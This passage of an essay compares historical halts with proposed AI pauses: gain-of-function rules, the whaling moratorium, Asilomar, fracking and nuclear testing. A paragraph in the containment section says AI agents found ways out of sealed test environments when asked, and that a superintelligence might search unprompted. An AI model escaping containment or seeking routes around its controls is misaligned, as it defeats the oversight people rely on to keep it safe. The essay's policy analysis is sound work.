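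A suspension that looked temporary has led to a ban on some experiments and a system of permission for others, much like the combination in Sanders and Casar's bill. It is similarly hard to decide which work the rules cover. Researchers first decide whether their own work needs a review, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the claims that no review is needed. The American Society for Microbiology said the new definitions were so broad that they would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The security non-profit NTI had already complained in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the 2025 order didn't define the research well.

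The suspension continued after the policy was published. NIH told researchers in a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the work would stay paused until officials had issued guidance and set up the review body. Neither step requires anyone to learn more about the pathogens. NIH expected the guidance within 120 days, or by mid-November. The policy itself also gives agencies 180 days, until January 2027, to issue their guidance.

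The prohibition on the most dangerous work has no restart condition, but it may not last. The government must review the policy at least every four years, and a later president could replace it as Trump replaced the previous one. It covers only federally funded work, because a ban on private research would need a new law. The rules have loosened and tightened with changes of government and public mood, so this is a poor example of a halt that ended because of the evidence. It better illustrates how officials can choose when to meet a condition if they can meet it by writing a document.

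### A whaling ban that outlasted its scientific condition

In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision, quoted by the California Coastal Commission (2010), committed the IWC to keep the ban under review based on the best scientific advice and, by 1990, to assess its effect on whale stocks and consider setting other limits. The IWC did not have to set other limits, and if it did nothing, they would stay at zero.

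The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two main reasons for the vote: scientists lacked the information to set safe catch limits, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better science could remove the first reason but not the second. The signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement are similarly divided.

Over more than eight years, the IWC's Scientific Committee developed a formula for setting catch limits, as the moratorium's text seemed to require. The formula, called the Revised Management Procedure, needs only past catches and estimates of how many whales there are now. To test it, the scientists simulated whale populations on computers, gave the formula misleading data, and used it to set catches for a simulated century. They wanted a rule that would protect the whales even when the people applying it were wrong about them.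 If a population appears to be below 54% of its original size, the formula sets the catch limit at zero.

In 1992 the IWC kept the ban for another year but seemed to be moving towards lifting it for minke whales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992). The next year it declined to adopt the formula, and the chairman of the Scientific Committee resigned in protest. It accepted the formula in 1994, but by then members also wanted an inspection scheme before any whaling resumed.

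The new condition had a real justification. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had secretly killed around 180,000 whales over several decades. The formula could set a safe catch limit, but the limit would do little good unless inspectors checked that fleets kept to it.

But the negotiators never finished the scheme. They argued about how many observers to put on ships, who would pay for them, whether to keep DNA records of the whales killed, and how to reduce the animals' suffering. In 2004 the chairman proposed a compromise that would have confined whaling to national waters for an initial period of perhaps five years. Some governments thought the safeguards were too weak, and some objected to any link between agreeing on the rules and lifting the ban.

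In 2005 Japan proposed a set of rules that would have ended the whaling ban. The proposal got 23 votes, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. It needed 39, three-quarters of the votes cast for or against. A year later the IWC's working group reported that the talks were at an impasse, and the commission planned no further formal work on them.

By then scientists had largely met the technical condition, at least for the few stocks with good enough data, but the political condition had become harder to meet. A government that thought killing whales was wrong had no reason to accept any inspection scheme, and just over a quarter of the votes could block a restart. In 2018 a majority of members declared that they would protect whales permanently. Nobody had voted for a permanent ban in 1982, but it's hard to see what evidence could now persuade those members to lift it.

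Countries that wanted to resume whaling found other ways. Members could exempt themselves from the moratorium by objecting within a fixed period, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan later did the same under pressure from the United States. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that would let it hunt.

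Japan continued to kill whales during the moratorium under an exception for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme didn't qualify. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Supporters of the ban still got most of what they wanted. These countries catch far fewer whales than the fleets of the 1960s did, and several populations have recovered strongly. An incomplete halt can therefore still do a lot of good if the harm depends on the total amount of the activity rather than on whether anyone does it at all.

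### Who decided, and what they stood to gain

The three halts seem to have lasted longer when people who wanted to resume had less control over the decision. The biologists could lift their own moratorium on genetic engineering. The American government both funded gain-of-function research and decided when to resume it. To resume whaling, the whaling countries needed the votes of governments that disliked it.

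If that pattern holds for AI, MIRI's treaty would be hard to end, because the United States and China would both have to agree. PauseAI's plan to let a large group of countries veto a safe system would make an indefinite pause an even more serious worry. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill looks most like the 2014 pause, since officials could end it by setting up a procedure. OpenAI's pauses were closer to the biologists' halt, except that OpenAI didn't need 150 people from other laboratories to agree before it restarted.

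But the value of the forbidden activity might explain the pattern just as well. Recombinant DNA promised new medicines, and the first, human insulin, won American approval in 1982. Whaling was a shrinking industry when the ban began, and most members of the IWC gave up little by keeping the ban. Companies and governments expect to gain far more from AI than whalers could have earned, so they would press much harder for a restart and be more tempted to leave a treaty that prohibited one. Although the whaling ban has lasted forty years, it is therefore weaker evidence that an AI halt would last forever than it first appears.

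A long halt might change this by leaving fewer people with a reason to want it to end. Whalers retired and their customers got used to other food. AI researchers might likewise move to other fields, though the potential profits could still attract new researchers.

### Mistakes that people can correct

A whaling catch limit set too high can usually be corrected, because scientists count fewer whales, regulators lower the limit, and most populations slowly recover. The Asilomar plan also relied on learning after research resumed, starting with strict containment and loosening the rules as researchers gained experience. If Yudkowsky is right that developers must succeed on their first critical try with a superintelligence, they wouldn't be able to learn this way.

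The biological cases are closer to AI than whaling is. Nobody can recall a microbe once it has spread, and a pandemic started by an enhanced virus might kill millions of people. The scientists of 1974 also had to decide what to do about a danger they couldn't measure. Asilomar succeeded, but its standard of proof is too weak for deciding whether to build something that might kill everyone, because humanity would very probably have survived those scientists' worst mistake.

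The microbiologists' method of containment is also hard to copy. AI developers would like an equivalent of the weakened bacteria, a system useful in the laboratory and harmless if it got out. They can already run models in sealed environments, but a model, unlike a weakened bacterium, can search for a way out. OpenAI's agents found several when the company asked them to look, and a superintelligence might look without being asked. Microbiologists could test how long a strain survived in soil or in a person's gut, whereas testing whether a very capable AI can escape may itself be dangerous.

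The whaling formula offers a more useful precedent. The Scientific Committee accepted that its data would always be poor and designed a rule that allowed for it. Regulators might design a similar rule for models only slightly more capable than existing ones. But the committee tested its rule in century-long simulations of whales, whose biology people understood reasonably well. Nobody has a comparable model of how a superintelligence would behave, so regulators could not test a rule for one in the same way.

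### One defector, or many

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the deferred genetic engineering experiments, and many of their leaders knew one another. Whaling needs ships and ports that other countries can watch, yet Soviet fleets hid many of the whales they caught, and the International Whaling Commission couldn't stop Japan from leaving. Gain-of-function research is easier to hide, and the American government mainly controlled the research it funded.

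Frontier AI has few developers, as genetic engineering did in 1974. But judging by MIRI's own figures, a long halt might eventually have to restrain thousands of groups.

A single defector from an AI halt could also do far more damage than one from the whaling ban. When Norway resumed hunting minke whales, the ban went on protecting other whales from other countries. If one country built an uncontrolled superintelligence, the other countries' compliance with the treaty might not help anyone. On Yudkowsky's view, an AI halt as widely broken as the whaling ban would fail, though it might buy some time first.

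### Three memorable cases

One of these three halts has never ended. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of halts that never end would run from about 1% to 91%. They aren't a random sample, because people remember them for involving famous scientists, the fear of a pandemic or the killing of whales. A halt that lapsed quietly on schedule would leave much less to write about.

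Other cases would give a different impression. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the American government ordered a six-month suspension of deep-water drilling, then lifted it several weeks early. In 2019 the British government stopped fracking in England and said it could not resume without compelling new evidence that it was safe. A new prime minister lifted that moratorium in September 2022 without such evidence, and her successor restored it the following month.

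The nuclear powers' voluntary halt to weapons tests, which began in 1958, is more relevant to Belrose's fear of a sudden jump. Soviet scientists could go on designing weapons without tests during the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months had set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded.

The examples also can't include a restart that came too soon and wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it. Humanity survived every restart we can study, and that would be true even if some of them had been very dangerous.
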